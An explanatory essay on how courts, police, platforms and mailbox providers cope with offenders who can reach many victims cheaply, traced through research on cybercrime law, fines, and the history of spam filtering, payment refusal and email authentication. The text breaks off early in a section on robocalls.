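# Enforcement Institutions Built for Offenders Who Reach Few Victims, and What AI Agents Do to Them

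## The assumption that each offender harms few people

Courts, police forces, online platforms and insurers mostly deal with wrongdoing one case at a time. When someone reports a burglary, an officer investigates it and a court tries the burglar. This works tolerably well because a burglar can only be in one house at a time, and choosing the house, getting in, carrying the goods out and selling them takes hours or days. A person who emails a fraudulent offer to a million addresses does not have this limit. The sender writes the message once and software delivers it overnight, so each additional recipient takes no extra effort.

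The burglar and the mass mailer differ in per-offender throughput, the number of victims one offender can harm, or try to harm, in a given period. An institution's enforcement capacity is the number of cases, reports or claims it can examine in a given period. The Niskanen Center's *Certainty as a foundation for justice* points out that police can patrol only so many streets and courts can process only so many cases. While throughput stays low, the caseload roughly follows the number of offenders, and budgets have some chance of keeping up.

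Three technologies have already broken that link: spam email, robocalls (automated phone calls) and botnets (networks of hijacked computers under one person's control). For each, the adaptation lag is the time between the harm becoming plainly visible and the first measure shown to reduce it. The newest candidate is the AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human direction. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it running, whether or not they intend what it does. Many agents running at once for one operator form an agent fleet. Do and Selvadurai (2025), in *Future Crime*, propose a new theory for designing cybercrime laws because AI-facilitated crime and ransomware are already straining the existing ones. The underlying problem predates AI agents, and the clearest descriptions of it date from the early 2000s.

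### One offender, one victim

Brenner (2004), in *Toward a Criminal Law for Cyberspace*, argued that police forces that cope with ordinary crime do badly against crime committed by computer because modern policing took shape in the nineteenth century around four features of crime in the physical world.

- **Proximity.** A pickpocket has to stand next to the victim. Offender and victim therefore tended to live in the same village or neighbourhood, and an investigation could start at the scene and work outwards.
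- **Scale.** A thief picks one pocket at a time and an arsonist sets fire to one building at a time. One offender and one victim is the default, and further victims have to come one after another.
- **Physical constraints.** A bank robber has to visit the bank beforehand, find a weapon and a disguise, and get away afterwards. Each step takes effort and exposes the robber to witnesses.
- **Patterns.** Crime clusters in certain places, and minor offences are far more common than serious ones, so police can send officers where trouble is likeliest.

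Brenner treats the one-to-one rule as a default with exceptions. Groups of offenders have always been able to attack one victim. One offender attacking many victims was rare before modern technology, though her footnotes mention a poisoner at a banquet and a robber who holds up a full stagecoach. Forgery shows why. Before about 1800, a forger had to falsify each document by hand and use it on one target before starting on the next.

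If each offender harms few people and most people obey the law most of the time, a modest professional police force can manage crime by reacting to each report. London set up such a force in 1829, and New York followed in 1845.

Brenner defines automated crime as the use of technology to multiply the number of crimes a person can commit in a given period. The offender can start the process and do something else while the software finishes it. Police then face a volume of offences they never planned for, on top of the burglaries and assaults they already handled. They also lose an agreed way of counting offences. Brenner asks whether one person who uses software to victimise 5,000 people has committed one crime or 5,000. The answer affects budgets, because an agency that counts 5,000 crimes may hire more staff to deal with a crime wave caused by one person, while an agency that counts one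 will hardly notice it.

Hiring more officers helps less than one might expect. As Brenner and Clarke (2005) explain in *Distributed Security*, while officers look for the person behind one offence, that person's software can commit hundreds or thousands more. The institution must pay another salary for each officer it adds, while the offender can commit more offences at almost no extra cost.

This argument is structural. Brenner acknowledges that she had very little data, because countries were not tracking cybercrime separately and many victims never noticed or never reported it. She also slightly simplifies physical crime. One of her footnotes cites an estimate that 10% of offenders commit about half of all offences, which means that an offender in that group commits, on average, about nine times as many offences as one outside it. A police force can cope with a ninefold difference, but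 software can produce a difference of a thousandfold or more.

### The price of committing a crime

Katyal, in *Criminal law in cyberspace* (2001), reached a similar conclusion by looking at money instead of time. The usual economic account of deterrence multiplies the sentence by the probability of capture. Katyal adds what he calls perpetration cost, the resources an offender must spend to commit the crime. A bank robber needs lookouts, weapons and inside knowledge, and has to split the takings among at least five or six people, whereas computer theft may take only one person and a computer.

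Criminal law had implicitly relied on that expense, so it needed no special rule against robbing ten thousand banks in a year. Katyal proposes "cost deterrence", meaning that the law should push criminals towards methods that cost them more. It should put barriers in the way of cheap methods before anyone uses them, as well as punish crimes afterwards. But the cheap methods are usually cheap for honest people too. Encryption, for example, protects private messages and also hides criminal ones. For tools like that, he prefers longer sentences for people who use them in a crime, which leaves lawful use alone.

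That solution depends on catching the offender. If nobody does, a longer sentence adds nothing to the punishment the offender can expect. High throughput threatens to lower the chance of capture.

### A few automated offenders against a fixed capacity

Some arithmetic shows how few automated offenders it takes. Brenner imagines a society of 10 million people in which 500,000 commit crimes more or less regularly. Of those, 200,000 are in prison or otherwise inactive, which leaves 300,000 active offenders. She gives no figure for offences per person, so suppose for illustration that each commits 10 a year, for a total of 3 million. Suppose also that the authorities can examine 300,000 cases a year, or one in ten.

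Now suppose 1% of the offenders automate, and each of those 3,000 people commits 10,000 offences a year, or 30 million in total. The other 297,000 carry on as before and add 2.97 million. The number of offenders is unchanged, but there are now about 33 million offences, so the same capacity covers about one case in 110, roughly one-eleventh of the former share.

The risk of punishment may then fall further. Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) describes a model in which that risk depends on how many other people are offending. When offences rise and capacity stays fixed, the risk attached to each offence drops, which tempts more people to offend. The same classroom with the same teacher can end up orderly or chaotic depending on an accident in the first few minutes. Extra capacity can therefore reduce both the number of violations and the amount of punishment handed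 out, because a credible threat seldom has to be carried out. A sudden elevenfold dilution of capacity works in the opposite direction. Burglars and shoplifters could benefit from a surge of automated fraud they had no part in, if the same officers handle both.

The same figures can also be read much more hopefully, because 1% of offenders in the illustration cause 91% of the offences. Stopping one of them prevents 10,000 offences a year, as many as stopping 1,000 ordinary offenders. Arresting all 3,000 of them would prevent 30 million of the 33 million offences, and a system that can examine 300,000 cases ought to be able to find them.

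Heavy offenders also leave more evidence to find. If the authorities drew their 300,000 cases at random, about 273,000 would come from the automated group, or 91 for each of its members. If just one examined case in a hundred revealed who was behind it, and the cases were independent, each automated offender would face a 60% chance of exposure in a year. In practice the cases are far from independent, because someone who hides well in one case hides the same way in the other 90, and examining more of them then achieves nothing. Exposure therefore depends on attribution, which means establishing which person is behind an act, account or agent.

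Police forces have long understood the value of going after the busiest offenders. Brenner cites a 2001 announcement by Surrey Police, in England, that it would concentrate on the comparatively small number of people responsible for a surprisingly large share of local crime. *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman, 2016) offers theoretical support from an unrelated field, showing in its models that targeted enforcement is more efficient than unfocused enforcement. It also finds that when the rewards of an illegal trade rise, resources spent before the market has grown have more effect than the same resources spent later. Victims suffer during a long adaptation lag, and if the finding about timing carries over to automated offences, the lag also makes the eventual remedy less effective.

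Handling cases one at a time hinders this kind of targeting. In one of Brenner's examples, a buyer sends a stranger $45 for a Beanie Baby, a collectable soft toy, that never arrives. Police and prosecutors know that such a case has no chance of reaching court. But a seller who does this to 10,000 people has taken $450,000, and a single theft of that amount would be assigned a detective. If each complaint goes to the victim's local police station, and each station considers only that victim's loss, nobody sees the larger crime. Class actions partly solve this problem in civil courts by joining many victims' claims in one case, but they still need a defendant who can be found and can pay.

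### Fines and offenders who cannot pay

If the authorities do catch the mass offender, a fine for each offence should make the total penalty grow with the number of offences. The penalty stops growing once the offender runs out of money.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out the theory for accidents. A person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the possible liability as $30,000, because that is the most anyone can collect. Shavell calls anyone who cannot pay the full amount judgment-proof, even if they could pay part of it. In his model, a strictly liable person with very low assets takes no care, and care rises as assets rise. Judgment-proof people also take up risky activities too often, a result that Shavell (2005) restates when analysing asset and insurance requirements.

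Shavell's model has one accident of a fixed size. The same ceiling applies to a person who commits many small offences, and there it produces a steep discount for volume. Let p be the chance that the authorities catch the offender, k the number of offences, f the fine for each, and W the offender's wealth. Then:

expected sanction per offence = p × min(k × f, W) / k

As an illustration, take a one-in-ten chance of capture, a $500 fine and an offender with $50,000.

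| Offences (k) | Fines owed | Fines collectable | Expected sanction per offence | The same if capture is certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $50 | $500 |
| 100 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50 | $500 |
| 1,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 | $5 | $50 |
| 10,000 | $5,000,000 | $50,000 | $0.50 | $5 |

The fine works as intended up to 100 offences. Beyond that, each further offence adds nothing to the total penalty, so the average penalty per offence keeps falling. Raising f makes no difference, because the offender is already losing everything. Better detection helps, but even certain capture leaves the sanction at $5 per offence for the largest run, a tenth of what the small offender faces with a 10% risk of capture.

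Confiscating the proceeds only partly closes the gap. Suppose each offence earns $1, and a court takes back every dollar on top of the $50,000. With a one-in-ten chance of capture, the scheme is still profitable on average after about 5,600 offences. Whenever capture is uncertain, money penalties alone will at some volume fail to deter a person who cares only about the average outcome.

Being poor and being hard to catch are different problems, although economists have often treated them as one. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose reserving "disappearing defendant" for the offender whom nobody can catch and "judgment proof" for the one who cannot pay. In the formula, hiding lowers p and poverty lowers W. The result is much the same for a regulator with an unpaid penalty, so "judgment-proof" here describes anyone too poor, too hidden or too far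 away for a fine or damages award to be collected. American robocall fines, many of which are uncollected, involve offenders of all three kinds.

Shavell finds each possible remedy imperfect. Compulsory liability insurance makes people pay in advance for the harm they are likely to do, but if the insurer cannot observe how careful they are, they may stop being careful. A minimum asset requirement excludes people who could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. Safety regulation is limited by what the regulator knows. Prison can deter people whom fines do not, but at a high cost to society. Liability can also extend to another party that has money and can control the person causing the harm, as when employers are liable for their employees.

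Fraudsters will not buy liability insurance, so the remaining options for deliberate crime are mostly prison and the solvent third party. Shavell's analysis fits more closely when an operator means no harm but carelessly launches a fleet of agents that can cause losses far greater than the operator's assets.

### Many victims or many offenders

A rise in the caseload does not by itself show that throughput has risen. The extra 30 million offences in the first illustration came from 3,000 people committing 10,000 each, but they could also have come from 3 million newcomers committing 10 each. An official looking at the complaints might not be able to tell which had happened.

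Some remedies would work much better than others. Arresting 3,000 of the newcomers would prevent 30,000 offences, about a tenth of one per cent of the increase. Limiting how much any one person can send, file or claim wouldn't help either, because every newcomer stays under the limit. Fines can still deter, since a newcomer with $50,000 can pay a $5,000 fine, but the chance of being caught has fallen because the same staff face eleven times as many cases. Faster and cheaper examination would raise that chance, as would a small charge or an identity check on each act, though the charge or check would also burden everybody who acts lawfully.

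With 3,000 automated offenders, by contrast, fines lose most of their effect, but removing each offender prevents a great deal of harm. Their high volume also helps identify them if the traffic passes through a chokepoint, which is a service that many offences must go through and that can refuse them in bulk, such as a bank, phone carrier or mailbox provider. Offenders can counter this by spreading the work over many accounts and names to look like 3 million newcomers.

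AI agents could produce either pattern. One operator might run a fleet of agents, or many people might each use a single agent to do something they previously lacked the skill or patience for. An institution can tell which is happening only by tracing the agents to the people who run them, and without that information it may well choose the wrong remedy.

### Brenner's remedy and the burden on victims

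Brenner concluded that no improvement in reacting to crime would be enough. Besides extra officers, she considered automated policing and "strike-back" tools that would let victims disable an attacking computer. She judged automated policing unrealistic for the foreseeable future on technical and legal grounds. She rejected strike-back tools because the attacker might be using a hijacked hospital computer. She therefore turned to prevention and wanted ordinary computer users to share the duty. This had a precedent in Anglo-Saxon England, where ten families formed a tything that could be fined if it failed to catch an offender. Professional police had since taken over that job, and she proposed returning part of it to citizens.

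She justifies this by comparing an unsecured computer to an unlocked house. Someone who leaves their house unlocked is the one who suffers if a burglar walks in, but an attacker can take over an unsecured computer and use it against other people. She considered a direct legal requirement to secure one's computer, similar to seat-belt laws, but rejected it for two reasons. Police can see from the road whether a driver is wearing a seat belt, while checking home computers would require intrusive inspections. Securing a computer also takes far more skill than fastening a belt.

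Under her proposal, a user who negligently fails to take reasonable precautions, and whose computer is then used to attack someone else, would be guilty of a minor crime modelled on the "criminal facilitation" offences of New York and several other states. The penalty might be a fine or a compulsory course in computer security. A user who takes no precautions and is the only one harmed would commit no crime but be deemed to have assumed the risk. Police could still investigate, and the offender would gain no defence, but the victim could no longer expect a response.

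The natural objection to this rule is that it punishes people for what a criminal did to them. Brenner considers the hardest version, in which a liquor-store clerk is held responsible for what a drunken customer does later. She replies that the clerk has no control over the customer, while the computer owner does control the computer. That is a fair answer for hijacked machines, but it doesn't apply to the fraud victim who harms nobody else and simply moves to the back of the queue. Brenner also says that criminal law exists partly to protect the young, the disadvantaged and the elderly, who are among the people least likely to have taken every reasonable precaution. Yet she wants the rule to apply whether or not the victim understood the risk, because its purpose is to make people learn.

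A year later, Brenner had partly changed her position. She and Clarke accept that amateurs could hardly compete with sophisticated attackers, and that it is unreasonable to expect individual users as a group to secure what they call a society's virtual border. They keep the duty on users but let them meet it by going online through a professionally secured portal. They also shift much of the responsibility away from individual users through licensed internet providers, certification and reporting for larger organisations, disclosure about product security, and compulsory cyber-risk insurance.

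Shifting the duty from users to providers places it on parties that have money and expertise and can see the traffic. Katyal had already favoured some responsibility for internet providers on those grounds, but had also seen the risk that they would drop subscribers too readily. A provider earns very little from any one subscriber, so if it has to answer for subscribers' crimes, its cheapest course is to drop anyone who looks risky. As a private company, it owes that person no constitutional protection and little explanation. Some of those it drops will be lawful users wrongly treated as offenders, and the provider bears almost none of the harm from these mistakes.

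## Spam email

USC Viterbi's *The Origin of Spam and Other Online Intrusions* (2019) defines spam as unsolicited commercial email. Filters and industry statistics usually also count scams, malicious attachments and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or card numbers). *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) put the cost of advertising by post at $250 to $1,000 per thousand letters, and cited a retail price for spam of under $80 per million emails. At those prices a letter costs at least 3,000 times as much as an email, so a spammer can profit from a response rate at which a mail-order company would lose money.

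### The first mass postings and the first blocklists

The first mass postings to cause widespread anger appeared on Usenet, a system of public discussion groups older than the web. In January 1994 someone posted a religious warning to every group. That April two immigration lawyers in Arizona, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, used a short program to advertise help with the US green card lottery in more than 5,000 groups. Complaints overwhelmed their internet provider's mail server, and the provider closed their account. Tennessee disbarred Canter in 1997, partly over the advertisement. By then other advertisers had moved to email, where they could buy or harvest address lists.

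Volunteers responded before governments did. In 1997 a group led by the engineer Paul Vixie began publishing a list of the IP addresses of machines that sent or supported spam. A mail server can check the address of each incoming connection against such a blocklist in a fraction of a second and refuse the message unread. Blocklists were the first response whose reach grew as fast as the spammer's, because one volunteer's decision to list a machine protects every mail server that uses the list.

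Spammers adapted to blocklists by sending from machines that weren't listed yet. Kanich and colleagues say blocklists drove the creation of modern large-scale botnets, because a spammer with thousands of hijacked home computers can lose some every day and keep sending. The blocklist they monitored in 2008 contained between 4 and 6 million addresses at any time. Some mail systems refused nearly everything from a machine once it was listed, while others kept accepting its messages as before.

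### How a statistical filter scores a message

A statistical filter classifies a message by its words, as well as or instead of by the machine that sent it. Researchers tested the idea in 1998, and the programmer Paul Graham's essay *A Plan for Spam* made it popular in August 2002. The filter first counts how often each word appears in known spam and in known legitimate mail. The figures below are invented for illustration.

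| Word | Spam containing it | Legitimate mail containing it | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pharmacy | 20% | 0.5% | 40 |
| discount | 15% | 3% | 5 |
| meeting | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |

Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the odds before reading are 1 to 1. For a message with all three words, the filter multiplies the ratios: 40 × 5 × 0.1 = 20. The odds are 20 to 1 that the message is spam, a probability of about 95%. If the threshold is 90%, the message goes to the junk folder. Multiplying the ratios assumes the words occur independently, which they don't, but the method works well in practice.

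The same calculation shows how a spammer can beat the filter. Adding another innocent word with a ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%, and the message gets through. If the spammer instead misspells "pharmacy", the factor of 40 disappears and the probability falls to 33%. The filter recovers once users report enough messages with the new spelling. It can also block legitimate mail. A real pharmacist's discount notice that doesn't mention a meeting scores 200 to 1 and is lost. Graham reduced this risk by training the filter on each user's own mail and by counting words in legitimate mail double. He reported missing fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 with no false positives (legitimate messages treated as spam), though only on his own mail.

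### The CAN-SPAM Act and the prosecutions

The US Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003, and it took effect on 1 January 2004. The Act bans false sender information and deceptive subject lines. Commercial messages must include a postal address and a working way to opt out, and senders must honour opt-out requests within ten business days. Senders do not need the recipient's consent beforehand. The Act also overrode stricter state laws, including a California law that required consent and was about to come into force. Only federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue under the Act, so recipients cannot.

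To comply, established companies mostly had to adjust their newsletters. Spammers who used hijacked computers were already breaking other laws and hiding their identities, so the requirement to include a postal address made little difference to them. Congress had also asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about a do-not-email list. In 2004 the agency advised against creating one because spammers could use it as a directory of working addresses.

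Prosecutors caught some large senders. In 2004 a Virginia jury convicted Jeremy Jaynes, one of the most prolific spammers of the time, under a state law, and a judge later sentenced him to nine years. Virginia's Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2008 because the law also covered anonymous non-commercial speech. Robert Soloway, whom prosecutors called the "Spam King", was sentenced to almost four years, also in 2008. Microsoft had won a $7 million judgment against him in 2005, but he was judgment-proof and kept spamming without paying it. Prison presumably stopped him, but it took years to arrange, and other senders took his place. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 120 billion spam messages a day in 2008.

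### What 350 million messages sold

People outside the spam business did not know whether it was profitable because they could not count the sales. Kanich and colleagues found a way to count them without sending any spam of their own. They infected eight machines with Storm, the software behind a large botnet, so that these machines relayed instructions from the botnet's master servers to the hijacked computers that sent the spam. The researchers replaced the links in messages that Storm was going to send anyway, so that the links led to their own copies of the advertised websites. The copy of the pharmacy site looked like the original but collected no card details.

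The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in spring 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of addresses targeted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Visits to the purchase page, counted as sales | 28 | 0.000008% |

The campaign made one sale for every 12.4 million addresses. The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88. The researchers estimated that they had handled about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, so the whole campaign would have earned around $7,000 a day, or about $3.5 million a year if it never paused. An advertiser who hired a spammer at $80 per million emails would have lost money, because delivery would have cost over $25,000, roughly 20 times the advertiser's likely share of the revenue. The researchers concluded that Storm's operators were probably running the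 pharmacy campaign themselves. If so, their profit margin might be thin enough for even modest new defences to hurt the business.

With only 28 sales, the true rate could be a third lower or nearly half higher than the measured rate through chance alone. Kanich and colleagues also call their results a single data point and warn against applying the rates to other campaigns. The figures for reach are firmer. A small part of one botnet targeted about 214 million distinct addresses in under a month.

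The researchers also added test accounts to Storm's address lists to see what the filters caught. Gmail let about one pharmacy message in 14,600 into the inbox and Yahoo about one in 58,000. None reached the Hotmail inboxes. A commercial filter at the researchers' department let through one in 760. These results cover one campaign over a short period, but they suggest that by 2008 people with accounts at the large providers saw very little of this spam. Filtering probably didn't reduce the amount sent, since Kanich and colleagues note that content filters had forced spammers to vary every message and send more of them.

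### McColo

On 11 November 2008, two network companies disconnected McColo, a hosting firm in San Jose, California, without the involvement of any court or police force. They acted after the journalist Brian Krebs showed them evidence that McColo housed the control servers of several large botnets. The hijacked computers could no longer receive instructions, and worldwide spam fell by an estimated half to three-quarters almost overnight.

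The operators found new hosts, and spam returned to about its previous level within four months. McColo was a chokepoint only because the operators had chosen to put so much in one place, and they could spread it out next time. A lasting chokepoint would have to be something spammers could not easily replace.

### Three banks

For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *Spamalytics*, collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010. Their software visited the linked sites and grouped those with similar pages. They concentrated on sites selling pharmaceuticals, replica luxury products and counterfeit software. They traced 69,002 website domains to just 45 affiliate programmes, which run the shops and pay spammers a commission on each sale.

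Buying something was the only way to find out who handled the money. The researchers attempted 120 purchases, each with a different prepaid Visa card. Banks authorised 76, of which 56 went through to payment, and most of the goods arrived. One order involved five countries. The site's domain came from a Russian registrar, its web server was in Brazil, the payment page was in Turkey, and the seller's bank was in Azerbaijan. The pills arrived from India ten days later.

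Each link in this chain was a possible place to intervene, and the researchers compared how hard each would be for a spammer to replace. A new domain could cost under a dollar, and there were thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked machines. But a new merchant account, which a seller needs to take card payments, took days or weeks to obtain, and few banks would knowingly accept spammers as customers. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam studied, and one of them, Azerigazbank in Baku, handled over 60%.

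The 95% figure assumes that each programme used the same bank for all its sites, which the test purchases largely confirmed. It also leaves out a lot of spam, because links to the three kinds of goods made up 38% of all links collected and the researchers excluded pornography and gambling. Phishing doesn't need a merchant account, so no bank can stop it by refusing one.

### When the payments stopped

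Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks their study had identified. In practice, brand owners applied the pressure by making test purchases and complaining to the card networks. The network then warned the seller's bank, which could contest the complaint but otherwise had to act to avoid escalating fines (Krebs on Security, 2012).

For *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) attempted 676 orders from 40 affiliate programmes over two years and obtained records of about 170 complaints. A merchant account usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The seller could then lose the money its bank had held back against refunds, often more than $1 million.

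The effect of complaints depended heavily on the brand owner's persistence. From November 2011 one large software company complained about every major programme selling counterfeit software, and complained again whenever a programme found a new bank. Programmes closed within weeks. One participant wrote on a Russian forum that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", OEM being the trade's name for counterfeit software. Two sellers survived by dropping that company's products, since only the brand owner could complain.

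Complaints about pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacies coped better. McCoy and colleagues recorded what happened after a merchant account was no longer used, whether or not anyone had complained about it.

| | No complaint | Complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software: no further successful purchases | 8 of 44 (18%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Pharmacy: no further successful purchases | 26 of 141 (18%) | 4 of 32 (13%) |
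| Pharmacy: next purchase went through a new bank | 66 of 141 (47%) | 25 of 32 (78%) |

The numbers are small, but the complaints seem mainly to have forced pharmacies to change banks, which was still expensive. Some programmes closed, and GlavMed, one of the biggest, stopped taking new orders in June 2012. Others mislabelled their sales as cosmetics or groceries. Early in the study about 90% of pharmacy transactions carried the correct code, but in the last two months around 70% carried a wrong one. Several sellers began telephoning new customers or demanding identity documents to keep out investigators, which also drove away real buyers. One affiliate complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. McCoy (2016) reports that rogue payment processors had built systems to detect test purchases and were sharing blacklists of suspected investigators.

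### Checking which domain sent a message

Email's original design let senders put any address in the "From" line, so blocking one domain achieved little because spammers could impersonate another. Engineers fixed this in stages between about 2003 and 2012 with three checks that rely on records a domain's owner publishes in the internet's public address directory.

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) is a published list of the servers allowed to send mail for a domain. The receiver compares the connecting server with the list for the domain in the return address, which readers don't normally see.
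- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a digital signature. The sending server signs the message with a private key, and the receiver checks the signature against a public key the domain's owner has published. A match shows that the domain vouched for the message and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties those results to the address the reader does see. The domain in the "From" line must match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The owner also states whether receivers should deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

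Suppose a spammer who owns cheap-pills.example sends a message that claims to come from bank.example. The message can pass SPF and DKIM for cheap-pills.example, but it fails DMARC because the visible domain is the bank's. If the spammer registers bank-security.example and writes from there, the message passes all three. The checks attribute a message to a domain, but they do not identify the person who registered it or show that the message is honest. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) lists authenticated senders among the reasons current phishing is hard to block.

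For years authentication was optional and many senders didn't use it. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo made it a condition of delivery for bulk senders, which Google defines as those sending close to 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Yahoo did not publish a threshold. Bulk senders must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and must keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. They must also let recipients unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click, and honour those requests within two days. On 5 May 2025 Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for domains sending more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer mailboxes, such as those at Outlook.com and Hotmail.

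Twenty years after CAN-SPAM, private companies were requiring senders to honor opt-outs much faster than the law requires. The companies could refuse the mail, so they did not need to find the sender or collect a fine. Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages after it changed its requirements. This shows that senders complied, but an authenticated message can still be spam.

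Spammers can also evade a volume threshold by dividing their mail among many domains. To send a million messages a day while staying below 5,000 per domain, a spammer needs 201 domains, which would cost about $200 at the bulk price Levchenko and colleagues reported. But mailbox providers are suspicious of new domains, and smaller senders must still pass some of the checks.

### What reduced spam, and how long it took

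Filtering cut the amount of spam people see. If we take 1994 as the year when the harm was plainly visible, the adaptation lag was about eight years with Graham's results on his own mail as proof that filtering worked, or 14 with the field test by Kanich and colleagues as proof. Blocklists helped sooner, but nobody measured their effect well in the early years.

The amount of spam sent took longer to fall. The disconnection of McColo came after 14 years, and its effect lasted about four months. A longer decline began around 2010. The security company Kaspersky put spam at about 85% of all email in 2009, 72% in 2012 and 55% in 2015. Its latest annual figure, from *Spam and phishing in 2025*, is 44.99%. Growth in legitimate mail does not easily explain this decline, because legitimate mail would have had to grow about sevenfold for the number of spam messages to stay the same.

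Payment refusal may be part of the reason, since it began in earnest in 2011, 17 years after the first mass postings. But police and companies were seizing botnets in the same period, and McCoy and colleagues measured sales and bank accounts, not the volume of email. There is strong evidence that payment refusal destroyed most of the trade in counterfeit software, but its effect on total spam is unknown. Prosecutions have the weakest record of the three, since they removed individual offenders but spam kept growing for years after the first convictions.

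Mail, a large Russian mailbox provider, reported that spam fell by a third in the third quarter of 2026 while total mail rose 12% (CNews, *Аналитика «Почты Mail» за III квартал 2026 г*, 2026). Its competitor Yandex 360 said that spammers had increasingly replaced mass mailings with small, targeted ones in the first half of the year (CNews, *«Яндекс 360»: почтовые спамеры перешли к точечным атакам вместо массовых рассылок*, 2026). If this shift is happening more widely, message counts are becoming a poorer guide to the harm spam does.

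### Spam written by AI

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) measures how much spam comes from large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda examined hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious messages that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

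Nobody can tell for certain whether a model wrote a particular email, so the researchers assumed that people had written nearly all email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used those messages to measure how often their three detectors mislabelled human writing as AI. All three showed a steady rise in AI-generated email after the release. Using the most precise detector, they estimated that by April 2025 AI generated at least 51% of spam and about 14% of business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment.

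The AI-written messages were more formal than human-written ones and had fewer mistakes, but they were no more urgent in tone. Some of the AI-written messages were reworded versions of one another, which Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) compares to marketers testing different wordings. Hao, quoted by Wang (2025) in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, said attackers were mainly using AI to improve their emails and had not changed their strategies.

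The sample contains only messages that Barracuda caught, so it cannot show how many AI-written messages got past. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken. The 51% is the share of messages written by AI, which is little evidence of how much spam was sent. Storm was already producing a unique version of every message in 2008 by filling templates with words from lists, so spammers had no shortage of text before language models arrived.

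Newer spam messages vary far more than a template allows, which weakens filters that look for familiar wording. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites tests in which detection accuracy dropped substantially after a language model rephrased the messages. The variation also weakens blocklists, which match signs seen before. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) describes security teams facing thousands of file fingerprints and other warning signs that never recur. Sender checks and payment refusal don't depend on wording, so rephrasing alone does not defeat them.

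### Lost mail and a few large gatekeepers

Every filter loses some legitimate mail. If a filter wrongly junks one legitimate message in 1,000, a person who receives 50 a day loses one about every 20 days, and it may be a job offer. When a server rejects a message outright, the sender usually receives an error notice, but when it files the message as junk, neither the sender nor the recipient is aware of the mistake. Kanich and colleagues found that Hotmail rejected most of Storm's spam outright, while Gmail accepted much of it and filed it as junk.

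Blocklists make broader mistakes because they can block a whole network over the conduct of a few machines. Around the end of 2004, the American provider Verizon blocked large ranges of European addresses to reduce spam, and its customers lost ordinary mail from abroad. Verizon later settled a class action. AI-written text may cause a new kind of error. In a small test by Teesside University researchers, Yahoo blocked 90% of 63 AI-written phishing messages but also flagged 58–66% of legitimate AI-written mail. Gmail let 86% of the phishing messages through. Many honest people now use AI to write their emails, so a filter that treats AI style as a warning sign would flag their mail too.

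The large mailbox providers have gained a great deal of power over senders. In 2008 Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail together accounted for about 16.5% of the addresses the Storm botnet targeted. The companies that own those three services now set rules that almost every business with a mailing list has to follow. A provider that sees billions of messages can spot a new spam campaign quickly, but its size also leaves lawful senders little choice but to comply. Katyal's worry about internet providers applies to mailbox providers too. A provider that wrongly rejects a small charity's newsletter loses almost nothing, while the charity may lose its donors.

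Larger senders have not had much success in court either. In 2022 the Republican National Committee sued Google, alleging that Gmail had sent millions of the committee's fundraising emails to spam folders at the end of each month. Google denied any political bias. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2023 and an amended version in 2024.

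## Robocalls

A robocall is a phone call that a machine dials or that plays a recorded or artificial voice. Many are lawful and some are welcome, such as a school's notice of a snow closure or a pharmacy's prescription reminder. In others, scammers offer fake debt relief or pose as a bank.

Cheap calls made fraudulent robocalls worthwhile. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, compares today's prices with those of about fifty years ago in its *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025). A long-distance call within the US then cost 25 to 50 cents a minute, and phone companies rounded every call up to a full minute. Wholesale calls to American mobiles now cost under a cent a minute, and some providers bill in six-second increments. A million six-second calls would have cost at least $250,000 then and can cost less than $1,000 now.

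### Consent, the Do Not Call Registry and caller ID

The United States restricted robocalls in 1991, before most Americans had email, by passing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Under the Act, callers need consent to make an automated or prerecorded call to a mobile phone, except in an emergency. They need written consent to play a recorded advertisement to a home landline. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) notes that recipients can claim $500 to $1,500 for each illegal call. The CAN-SPAM Act gives recipients of spam email no such right.

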